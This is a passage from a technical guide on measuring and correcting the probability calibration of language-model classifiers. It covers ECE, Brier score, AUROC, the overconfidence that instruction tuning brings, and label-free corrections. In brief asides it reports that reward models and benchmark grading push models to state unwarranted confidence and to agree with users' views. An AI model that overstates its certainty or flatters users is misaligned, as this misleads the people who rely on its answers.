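A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 don't guarantee good calibration. If we apply the fitted line to the example, the three scores become 0.74, 0.30 and 0.04. A new regression on the same messages would give a perfect slope and intercept, but the middle group's score is still 10 points too low. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 also cause problems because their log-odds are infinite. We have to move them slightly inwards before fitting the regression, and how far we move them can affect the slope. If the scores separate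 the positive test cases perfectly from the negative ones, which happens easily with few positives, the slope has no finite value.

### Ranking and cost

The measure of discrimination that was 0.88 in the example is usually called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Recalibration with a strictly increasing function does not change AUROC, so it is a useful check on where a gain came from. If AUROC rises, the classifier has become better at telling cases apart.

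AUROC can't show whether the probabilities are usable. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues compares two models of cardiovascular risk on data from 2 million British patients. The models had almost the same AUROC, 0.771 and 0.776. At a threshold of 20% risk, the first model would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment. The second overestimated risk and would have selected 206.

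The measure closest to the purpose of a classifier is its expected cost at the threshold in use. In the example with a threshold of 0.8, using the observed frequencies cut it from 0.45 to 0.30 per message. Medical researchers often report net benefit instead:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and t is the threshold. Flagging nothing has a net benefit of zero. The raw scores have a net benefit of 0.21 − 0.09 × 4 = −0.15, so at this threshold using the classifier is worse than flagging nothing, even though its AUROC is 0.88.

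The decision threshold has to stay at the value implied by the misclassification costs. Searching for the threshold that minimizes total cost is itself a form of recalibration, so doing it both before and after the correction removes the gain from the comparison.

Accuracy can fall even when recalibration improves the probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues (2024) used data from 894 women to recalibrate a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant and whose probabilities had been too low. The threshold for advanced surgery was 10%, which treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation. Recalibration improved the Brier score and every other strictly proper measure, but accuracy at the threshold got clearly worse. This happened because higher probabilities put more women above the threshold, and accuracy weights both errors equally.

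### Where ECE misleads

ECE is by far the most common measure of calibration in work on language models, but it has several weaknesses. One is that the constant forecast described earlier gets a perfect ECE despite being useless. In the example, giving every message a score of 0.30 lowers the ECE from 0.130 to 0 but worsens the Brier score from 0.148 to 0.210. *CALIBER* pairs ECE with the Brier score and AUROC for this reason.

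ECE can also be small when positive cases are rare, even if the high scores are badly calibrated. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages break the rule. A classifier gives 9,800 messages a score of 0.01, and 20 of them break the rule. It gives the other 200 a score of 0.90, and 80 of them break the rule. The ECE is only 0.018, because the high-scoring messages are just 2% of the total. But moderators who act on those messages will be right 40% of the time, rather than the 90% implied by the scores. Measuring calibration separately for cases above the threshold would reveal the problem. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes a similar weakness where accuracy is high, since a model that is always very confident then has a low ECE.

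The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose half of the cases score 0.61 and are positive 64% of the time, while the other half score 0.69 and are positive 66% of the time. With ten bins of equal width, both groups fall into the same bin, so their errors cancel and the ECE is 0. With twenty, the groups fall into separate bins and the ECE is 0.03.

In small samples, ECE is too high on average. In a bin of 20 cases that all have a true probability and a score of 0.5, the number of positives will rarely be exactly 10, and the average gap between score and observed frequency is about 0.09. Chance gaps in different bins can't cancel, because ECE uses their absolute values. For a perfectly calibrated classifier with evenly spread scores, 200 test cases in ten bins give an average ECE of about 0.07, and 2,000 cases give about 0.02.

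*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) found, in simulations based on image classifiers, that this bias is most severe for perfectly calibrated models. A small test can therefore miss much of the benefit of a good correction. If a correction completely removes an error of 0.13, the measured error on 200 test cases may still be 0.07.

### Better estimates of calibration error

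An easy improvement is to give each bin the same number of cases instead of the same width. Roelofs and colleagues found that this reduced the bias of every binned estimator they tested. They also propose choosing the number of bins with a sweep, which starts with two bins and adds more as long as the observed frequency rises from each bin to the next. For ten image classifiers, they checked which of three recalibration methods scored best under each measure. Ordinary ECE gave the same choice as their best estimate of the true calibration error for three classifiers, and the sweep did for seven.

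Debiased estimators subtract the part of ECE that chance would produce. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) treats each bin's observed frequency as a draw from a normal distribution, estimates how much this random variation adds to the average gap, and subtracts it. It warns that the uncorrected bias can differ between models, so even ranking models by ECE is unsafe. In tests by Roelofs and colleagues, a debiased estimator did better than the sweep for perfectly calibrated models and worse for miscalibrated ones.

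Calibration error can also be estimated by measuring how much a correction helps on new data. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, fit a recalibration function on one part of the test set and measure how much it lowers a proper score on the rest. No recalibration can lower the expected score by more than the true calibration error, so on average the result is a lower bound. To compare estimators, they took the predictions of 176 real classifiers and drew new labels from known probabilities, so the true error was known. For the average absolute gap, most estimators that fit and measure on the same data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of the trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of the new method.

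Nevertheless, ordinary ECE with 15 equal-sized bins estimated the average absolute gap about as accurately as the default new method in this comparison, with no statistically significant difference between them. The classifiers worked on tables of data rather than text, and the test sets had about 900 to 10,000 cases. On this evidence, equal-sized bins are a reasonable default for yes/no scores with about a thousand or more test cases.

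Tiny changes in the scores can also greatly change the ECE. A classifier that gives 0.5 to every case is calibrated if half the cases are positive. Suppose the scores of the positive cases then rise to 0.501 and the others fall to 0.499. Ten equal-width bins have an edge at 0.5, which separates the two groups, so the ECE rises from 0 to 0.499. With 15 bins, both groups share the middle bin and the ECE stays at 0. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) cites a proof that a classifier can be arbitrarily close to a calibrated one and still have an ECE near one half.

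*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) instead measures how far the scores would have to move to become calibrated, which in this case is 0.001. It shows that this distance is at most the binned ECE plus the average bin width. Smoothed versions of ECE avoid bin edges by estimating the observed frequency at each score from all nearby cases, with the most weight on the nearest. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) notes that such methods replace the choice of bins with a choice of how widely to smooth. The smoothed curve also needs an accompanying plot of the score distribution. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found two recalibration methods hard to compare without information about how well the corrected scores separated the cases.

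### The floor for models that report two decimals

Jev's rounding to two decimals limits how well calibrated its probabilities can be on rare events. In 2.4 million answers about crash reports, it never returned a probability of 0, so its lowest score was 0.01. The mean score is then at least 0.01, whatever the base rate ρ. Because positive and negative gaps can cancel in the mean but not in the ECE,

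ECE ≥ mean score − ρ ≥ 0.01 − ρ

If every score is at least 0.01 and 0.2% of messages break a rule, the ECE is at least 0.008. The scores of a million messages would then add up to at least 10,000 expected violations, when there are actually 2,000. If the model gives a score of 0 to a share w of the messages and at least 0.01 to the rest, the lower bound on the ECE falls to 0.01(1 − w) − ρ, where ρ is the share of messages that break the rule.

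Rafe and Das, who derived this limit, saw its effect in their scores for mentions of pregnancy. The mean score was 1.18%, but only 0.12% of reports scored above 0.5. Four fifths of the mean came from reports with the minimum score of 0.01. Recalibration can remove this floor by mapping 0.01 to a smaller number, but it can't distinguish between the reports that share that score. Rounding does make measurement easier, because with at most 101 possible values, one can calculate the ECE separately for each value without bins.

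### "This is a yes" and "my answer is right"

So far, the score has been the probability of a yes. Many papers on language models instead test the probability that the model's answer is correct. For a yes/no question, this confidence is the score when the model answers yes and 1 minus the score when it answers no. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, define both ECE and AUROC using this confidence.

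The two versions can give quite different results. In the example, the top and bottom groups both have a confidence of 0.95. The answers are right for 70% of the top group and 98% of the bottom group, or 87.5% of their 800 messages combined. The middle group has a confidence of 0.60, and 40% of its answers are right. The ECE of the confidence is therefore 0.100, compared with 0.130 for the score. The AUROC falls from 0.88 to 0.72 because it now measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

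Errors can even cancel completely. Suppose a classifier gives half of the messages a score of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and that 80% of the first half and none of the second break the rule. Its confidence in its answers is always 0.9 and it is right 90% of the time, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. But every score is 10 points too high as a probability of breaking the rule. To set a threshold or estimate prevalence, one should test whether the probability of a yes is calibrated. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, calibrated confidence is enough for deciding which answers to check.

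### Confidence intervals and paired comparisons

A bootstrap is the simplest way to get a confidence interval for most of these measures. One draws a new test set of the same size from the original, with replacement, recalculates the measure, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results span the 95% confidence interval.

If each document supplies several judgments, the bootstrap should draw whole documents. Suppose people check each message against 16 rules, and errors on the same message have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average is then 1 + 15 × 0.2 = 4 times as large as for independent judgments, so the interval should be twice as wide. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for grouped data, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library, draws whole groups in its bootstrap. Several samples of a model's answer to one question should also be drawn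 as a group. When the data are split for fitting and testing, all the judgments on a document should stay in the same set.

Resampling adds random variation, which pushes ECE up further. Rafe and Das calculate the average increase over the bootstrap samples and shift the interval down by that amount. It also helps to know what ECE chance alone would produce, which one can find by keeping the scores, drawing new labels as if each score were the true probability, and calculating the ECE of many such simulated sets.

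A comparison of two methods should use the same cases for both. For the Brier score or log loss, one takes the difference in penalty for each case and calculates the standard error of the average difference, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) sets out. If a correction fitted on other data changes the three scores in the example to 0.70, 0.40 and 0.02, the Brier score improves by 0.027, with a standard error of 0.005. Treating the two results as coming from separate sets of messages would double the standard error. ECE and AUROC are not averages over single cases, so for these one can recalculate both methods' results on each bootstrap sample and look at the difference.

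For yes/no decisions, McNemar's test compares two methods using only the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong. At a threshold of 0.5, the correction changes the decision on the 200 messages in the middle group, fixing 120 errors and introducing 80. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time. A team that tries many corrections also has to adjust for the number of comparisons, because the best result may be due to chance.

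### Wrong and disputed labels

All of these measures treat the labels as correct, so random labelling mistakes make a calibrated classifier look overconfident. If 5% of positives are labelled negative and 5% of negatives are labelled positive, cases with a true probability of 0.99 will be labelled positive only 94% of the time, and cases with a true probability of 0.01 will be labelled positive 6% of the time. A correction fitted to such labels would pull calibrated scores towards 0.5.

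Labels that are wrong mostly in one direction can hide a classifier's miscalibration. Moderation logs, for example, may miss violations that nobody reported. If they miss 20% of violations, a group of messages in which 90% break the rule will appear to have a violation rate of 72%. A classifier that scores those messages at 0.72 will then look perfectly calibrated, although its score is 18 points too low. Having people reread a sample of messages, including some that the logs list as harmless, can reveal the missed violations.

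People also disagree about borderline cases. Rafe and Das dropped cases when their coders were tied or found the text unclear, which removed about 2% of the judgments. A probability near 0.5 is often most appropriate for such cases, so dropping many of them makes a test easier and favours extreme scores. One alternative is to use the share of people who said yes as a fractional label. At the least, one can calculate the results twice, counting every disputed case first as a yes and then as a no.

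### What a report of an improvement should contain

Developers rarely publish any of this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports of nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. Most of the benchmarks in those reports already provide a way to check whether an answer is correct, so adding a calibration measure would require only a confidence score. For medical models, the 2024 paper by Van Calster and colleagues recommends reporting AUROC, a reliability diagram, net benefit and a plot of the scores for positive and negative cases. A claim to have improved a language-model classifier's probabilities needs somewhat more:

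- what the score means (the probability of a yes or of a correct answer) and how the program obtains it from the model
- where the test cases came from, how many were positive and negative, and which other cases served for fitting and choosing
- reliability diagrams before and after the correction, with error bars and the number of cases at each point
- the Brier score or log loss before and after, next to that of a constant forecast at the base rate
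- AUROC before and after, to separate better calibration from better discrimination
- ECE with the type and number of bins, and the slope and intercept with the convention used
- the cost or net benefit at the threshold in use, compared with flagging everything and flagging nothing
- a confidence interval for the improvement itself, from paired results and whole documents
- who made the labels, how often they disagreed and what happened to the disputed cases
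- for any method that changes the model, the result of fitting a simple recalibration to the original scores with the same labels

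## Why instruction-tuned models misstate their probabilities

Developers usually build a chat assistant in two stages. They first train a base model to predict the next token in a large collection of text. They then turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it to imitate example replies, and usually also by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The base model's answer probabilities are often fairly well calibrated, but the second stage tends to make their calibration worse.

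In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues reported that language models' probabilities were informative on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format, and that training a model as an assistant could degrade them. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 made the effect widely known with a plot of calibration before and after that training. Developers have since replaced the models in both reports, so evidence on current models has to come from newer comparisons.

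### Why text prediction favours calibration

Base models train on log loss, which is a strictly proper scoring rule. For a yes/no question, the effect of a small change in the log-odds z depends on the derivative of the log loss:

d(log loss)/dz = s − y

For a group of cases with the same score s, the derivative of the log loss with respect to the log-odds averages s − o, where o is the observed frequency. If messages with a score of 0.95 break the rule 70% of the time, the average is 0.25, so lowering their log-odds slightly would reduce the loss. The group's loss is lowest when the score equals the observed frequency.

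In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend this argument to answers of any length. They prove that a model's confidence in its answers is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on that confidence alone would lower its log loss. They assume, without a full proof, that training on text finds any loss-lowering adjustment of this kind that is easy to learn. For a long answer, the adjustment has to begin at the first token, so it is easy to learn only if the model can predict from the question alone which answer it will give. A one-token yes or no meets this condition automatically.

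More than 650 experiments tested the idea on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. A model's confidence on each question was the share of its 50 sampled replies that gave the most common answer. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

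The argument has several limits. It applies only to questions that resemble the training text, and questions about a company's own moderation policy may not. Log loss rewards predicting what a text will say, so if most pages repeat a false claim, a well-trained base model will give that claim a high probability. A model can also be calibrated over a whole dataset while its probabilities are too high on some topics and too low on others. If the model reasons before answering, it often can't predict its conclusion, and the base models in these experiments were poorly calibrated on maths problems when they reasoned first. Finally, the argument assumes training with a proper loss, which most reinforcement learning does not use.

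### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning gives each output y a reward R(y) and changes the model to raise the average reward. With no other constraint, the best strategy is always to give the output with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this happens even if the reward is a perfect measure of what people want. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, multiplied by a weight β. If π₀ is the starting model and π the new one, training maximises

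Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) handles this constraint with a Lagrange multiplier λ and sets the derivative for each output to zero:

R(y) − β[log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

Solving for the new probability gives

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/β + constant

The constant is the same for every output, so it disappears when we subtract the equation for "no" from the equation for "yes":

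new log-odds = old log-odds + (R_yes − R_no)/β

Suppose the starting model gives a group of messages a calibrated score of 0.7, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model can't tell these messages apart, so the effect of training depends on the average reward for each answer, which is 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no". With β = 0.1, the log-odds of "yes" rise by (0.7 − 0.3)/0.1 = 4, from 0.85 to 4.85. The model now outputs "yes" with a probability of 0.99, although still only 70% of the messages break the rule.

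The table shows the new score for several starting scores and two penalty weights.

| Calibrated starting score | New score, β = 1 | New score, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.992 |
| 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.9994 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99996 |

When β is 0.1, the new scores are far too extreme but still in the right order. The new log-odds are about six times the old ones near the middle of the table and 4.6 times at 0.90, so dividing them all by a single number would correct most of the error. This works only if the scores are precise enough. A service that rounds to two decimals would return 1.00 for both of the last two rows, making the two groups impossible to tell apart.

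Korbak and colleagues describe the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In the worked example, the reward multiplies the odds of "yes" by e⁴, or about 55, without any new information about the messages. This is reasonable for choosing an answer, since "yes" is the better choice at 0.7, but the output probability no longer measures how likely the answer is to be right.

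Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preventing collapse onto a single output. But GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reply that at commonly used low weights, such as 0.001, even the optimal policy gives effectively only one answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that when a model can't represent the ideal distribution exactly, a weak penalty with right/wrong rewards pushes it towards ever fewer correct outputs. These accounts are compatible because the formula covers both strong and weak penalties. At β = 0.01, for example, it turns a starting score of just 0.55 into 0.99996.

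The formula describes where ideal training on the question itself would end. Real training stops earlier and mostly rewards whole replies to other kinds of requests, so the formula can't predict a particular commercial model's score. But it shows that a model can become overconfident even when the reward is correct and the training succeeds.

### Preference training and reward models

Many requests have no answer key, so developers collect people's choices between pairs of replies. They often fit a reward model to these choices, so that the difference between two rewards is the log-odds that people prefer one reply to the other. If 70% of people prefer reply A to reply B, the reward difference is 0.85. Suppose the starting model gives both replies the same probability. With β = 1, the trained model chooses A over B 70% of the time, matching the raters, but with β = 0.1 it chooses A 99.98%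 of the time. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, has the same optimum in theory.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this concentration "preference collapse" and argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is right. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three trained with DPO and one listed as trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. On 2,000 questions about general knowledge, medicine and science, the models were 43% to 63% accurate and had expected calibration errors of 14.2% to 20.1%.

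Xiao and colleagues picked these four models because they were poorly calibrated, so the figures don't show how common the problem is. They left out the official Llama-3.1-8B partly because its calibration was decent. Their main purpose was to test a further round of fine-tuning as a remedy.

Nakkiran and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that preference training worsens calibration. They compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one that other developers had trained to imitate example replies, and one trained with DPO after that imitation step. The DPO version was clearly the worst calibrated. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it separates the effect of preference training from that of imitation training, which most comparisons combine.

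Reward models can also directly give higher scores to confident wording. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues in which reward models often gave higher scores to replies that expressed high confidence, whether or not they were correct. Even a small difference in score can have a large effect. If "I'm 95% sure" scores 0.2 higher than "I'm 70% sure" and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the first phrase over the second by e², or about 7. This mainly affects the confidence that a model states in words. A bare "yes" or "no" contains no such wording, although the effect could spread to its probability.

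Grading can also reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, argue that this happens when a benchmark scores "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 on average, while abstaining scores zero, so a developer who optimises for such benchmarks will get a model that rarely expresses doubt.

### Imitating single answers

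Before reinforcement learning, developers usually fine-tune the model on example replies, and this step can make it overconfident. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that instruction tuning led to visible overconfidence in several open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, regardless of which examples the developers had used. Yet this step uses log loss, so by the earlier argument it should preserve calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues' imitation-trained Mistral model did stay better calibrated than the DPO version.

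Instruction tuning may harm calibration because the training examples differ from the test questions. Log loss calibrates a model on its training data, but in instruction tuning each request typically comes with one reply, often from a person or a stronger model that knew the answer. Confident answers in the examples are therefore nearly always right, and a model that learns to match that confidence will be overconfident on questions it finds hard.

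Training on the same examples repeatedly makes this worse. For a single example with the answer "yes", the log loss is −log s, which keeps falling as the score s approaches 1. Normally, similar cases with different answers stop the score from rising. But if the model passes over a small training set several times, it can memorise each answer separately, and the differing answers no longer hold the score down.

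### A lean towards yes or no

Overconfidence pushes scores toward 0 or 1. A model can also consistently favour one answer, which shifts the log-odds of every case by roughly the same amount. If this adds 1 to the log-odds of yes, a message with a true probability of 0.30 gets a score of 0.54, and a system with a threshold of 0.5 flags it.

Rewards can produce such a lean when they treat the two errors differently. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a missed violation earns 0 and a false alarm earns −1. For a message that breaks the rule with probability p, the average reward is 2p − 1 for "yes" and 1 − p for "no". The difference is 3p − 2, which is negative when p is below two thirds. With β = 0.1, a calibrated starting score of 0.60 falls to 0.17, while 0.70 rises to 0.86. The training has built a threshold of two thirds into the score, so someone who later sets a threshold by weighing the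 two errors will count the difference between them twice.

A model can also favor a particular word or letter, whatever it stands for. In *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026), language models judged whether statements were true by answering A or B. Swapping the meanings of the letters changed the probability of the same judgment so much that the experimenters assigned the letters at random throughout. Random assignment cancels the bias over a whole dataset, but each individual score is still too high or too low, which makes the ranking less accurate.

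The wording of the question may also distort the model's probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that training on human feedback can make models agree more with the user's views. A leading question such as "This message is harassment, isn't it?" may therefore get a higher probability of "yes" than a neutral one.

Models don't all lean in the same direction. The models in Zhang and colleagues' tests favoured yes, but OLMo-2-7B missed many harmful items in Hu's tests, which suggests that it favours "safe". The two studies used different tasks and prompts, and a high miss rate can also come from poor ranking. Developers therefore have to measure the size and direction of the lean for each combination of model and prompt, instead of correcting every model by the same amount.

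### Base and instruction-tuned models compared

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU in June 2026. To separate the effect of the training from that of the chat template (the markers and layout that divide a conversation into user and assistant turns), they tested each instruction-tuned model once with the base model's plain prompt and once with its own template. They measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters.

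| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat template | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 63% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74% | 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 68% | 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49% | 58% |
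| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73% | 74% |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 | 68% | 73% |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points, roughly tripling the average ECE from 0.062 to 0.193. The chat template added another 2.7 points of ECE and 1.1 points of accuracy. Calibration got worse in all six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Without the template, the increase in ECE ranged from 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 32 points for Gemma 3 4B.

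With the template, Gemma 3 4B was wrong on 42% of the questions and had an ECE of 0.42, so it must have been almost certain of nearly every answer. Its Brier score was also 0.42. The article describes these measures as covering all four options, but a Brier score that high is possible at this accuracy only if it covers the chosen answer alone. The table therefore shows the calibration of the model's confidence in its chosen answer, which can differ from the calibration of a yes/no score.

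A useful baseline for the Brier score here is a constant forecast that ignores the model's confidence and always gives its average accuracy. All six base models did better than this baseline. With the chat template, only the two Llama models did better among the six instruction-tuned models, and the other four did worse.

The comparison can't show which part of instruction tuning worsened calibration, because each developer combined several methods. It also covers exam questions rather than classification.

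Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then showed the models the same answer either as the assistant's own or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be right. The models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own. The difference averaged 16 percentage points when confidence was measured by the probability of the token "true", 18 points for stated percentages and 27 points for phrases such as "very high". ECE was also 10 to 26 points higher. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model tested, showed the same pattern, but its ECE differed less, by 8 to 11 points.

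*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect in Gemma 3 12B. The model answered a two-choice question, received advice and answered again. It changed its answer 13% of the time when it could see its first answer and 33% of the time when it could not. A classifier that reads the probability of the first answer token avoids this problem, which affects systems that ask "How sure are you?" after the answer.

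### Well-calibrated and underconfident exceptions

Instruction tuning sometimes improves calibration. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, compared eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on sorting 500 voice-assistant requests into 60 categories. Calibration was worse after tuning in five pairs and better in three. The ECE of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.173 to 0.066, and that of Qwen2.5-3B from 0.220 to 0.085.

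The models in this study wrote their answers freely, and the study measured confidence as the probability of the whole answer. A base model may split its probability among several ways of writing the same category, or put some of it on unrelated text. This lowers its measured confidence even when it strongly favours one category. Some of the improvement may therefore come from tuned models keeping to the requested format. A yes/no score that considers only the two answers would not show that part of the improvement.

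The effect of instruction tuning on calibration depends heavily on the test. Tuning lowered Llama 3.1 8B's ECE from 0.396 to 0.329 in Ganesh and colleagues' study, but raised it from 0.066 to 0.118 on MMLU, even with a plain prompt. A model's calibration on exam questions is therefore a poor guide to its calibration as a classifier.

Newer models also differ widely in calibration. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) tested eleven open models on five classification datasets with up to 151 categories, without task-specific training or recalibration. Qwen 3.5 9B had an average ECE of 0.053 with the best scoring method, compared with 0.086 for the decision model Jev. Gemma 4 31B was more accurate, at 80% against 75%, but its token scores had an ECE of 0.190. That is close to its error rate of 20%, so it too gave almost all its answers a probability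 near 1.

The figure of 0.053 is somewhat optimistic because Cook and Song chose the best of many combinations using the same test data. Another scoring method gave 0.107 for the same model. The best method also divides each category's log-probability by the number of tokens at which the model had a real choice. When there are several such tokens, this makes the scores less extreme, much as dividing the log-odds by a fitted number would. A "yes" or "no" answer has only one such token, so the division doesn't change a yes/no classifier's scores.

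Some models are underconfident. When Nakkiran and colleagues let models reason before answering school maths problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many replies gave a different one. Both base and instruction-tuned models were underconfident on these problems, although the instruction-tuned models were overconfident on harder maths.

A yes/no classifier that takes a vote over several reasoning runs can also be underconfident if its score is the share of runs that agree with the majority. Suppose each of nine runs independently gives the right answer with probability 0.8. The majority is then right 98% of the time, but on average only about 80% of the runs agree with it. Making this classifier's scores less extreme, on the assumption that language models are always overconfident, would worsen its calibration.

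### Scores that are too extreme, shifted or badly ranked

These causes distort the scores in different ways. The table shows how each would affect the three groups of messages from the earlier example, whose true frequencies are 0.02, 0.40 and 0.70.

| True frequency | Too extreme (log-odds tripled) | Shifted towards yes (1.5 added to log-odds) | No ranking (base rate for all) |
|---|---|---|---|
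| 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.30 |

Scores that are too extreme have a calibration slope below 1, here one third, with an intercept of 0. Dividing the log-odds by three restores the true frequencies. Decisions at a threshold of 0.5 were already correct, so this fault can go unnoticed until someone sets a different threshold. At 0.8, for example, the system would wrongly flag the top group.

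Kumaran and colleagues tested a Gemma model on 40,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities and had to divide its logits by 3.3 to minimize its calibration error. This turns a raw score of 0.99 into 0.80. The model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones 88% of the time, so it was informative but wrongly scaled. After the correction, an ECE of 0.09 remained, so the extreme scores were not the only fault.

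Shifted scores have a slope of 1 and a nonzero intercept, which is −1.5 here. Subtracting 1.5 from the log-odds corrects them. Dividing the log-odds cannot, because it moves every score towards 0.5 but never across it. The middle group would stay above 0.5 even though only 40% of its messages break the rule.

Poor ranking lowers AUROC, which is 0.88 in the first two cases and 0.50 in the last. Recalibration can't fix poor ranking, and instruction tuning may worsen it by making scores depend more on irrelevant wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrases of the same questions and found that the chat version's answers varied more with the phrasing.

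Real classifiers often have several of these faults at once, and ECE alone does not show which. In Cook and Song's tests, Gemma 4 31B had an ECE of 0.107 when it chose a phrase such as "very confident" after its answer, and 0.190 when they used its token probabilities. But the token probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 67% for the phrases. The token probabilities are therefore the better starting point for anyone with labelled examples, despite their higher ECE.

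## Correcting scores without labelled examples

A team that has just written a moderation rule often has plenty of messages but no labels. Several methods can adjust a classifier's scores without labels, but each relies on an assumption, such as that the two answers are equally common or that the base model is well calibrated. If the assumption is wrong, the method can make the scores worse.

### Measuring the lean on an empty input or a batch

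Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021, looks for a lean towards one answer by running the prompt with an empty message, such as a space or "N/A". It divides each answer's probability by the probability that the same answer gets on the empty message, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a yes/no question this amounts to

new log-odds = log-odds of the score − log-odds of the score for an empty message

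If the empty message scores 0.30, the correction adds 0.85 to the log-odds of every message, and a score of 0.60 becomes 0.78.

The correction assumes that an unbiased classifier would give an empty message a score of 0.5. That is reasonable when the question is whether a film review is positive. But an empty message breaks no rule, so a moderation classifier is right to give it a low score, and the correction treats this correct answer as bias. The method also assumes that the bias is the same on real messages as on empty ones. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (Gundem, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that averages over random strings from the task's own texts, which are at least closer to real input.

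Batch calibration, from a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, uses real messages. It divides by the mean score over a batch of unlabelled cases:

new log-odds = log-odds of the score − log-odds of the mean score

In the 1,000-message example, the mean score is 0.43, which has log-odds of −0.28. The correction therefore adds 0.28 to the log-odds of every message.

| Score | After batch calibration | Observed frequency |
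|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

All three scores were already too high, and all three go up. The ECE rises from 0.130 to 0.154 and the Brier score from 0.148 to 0.156. Batch calibration assumes that the two answers are equally common, so it reads a mean of 0.43 as a lean towards no, when in fact only 30% of the messages break the rule. (Someone who knew the base rate could add its log-odds back, which would bring the middle score down to 0.46.)

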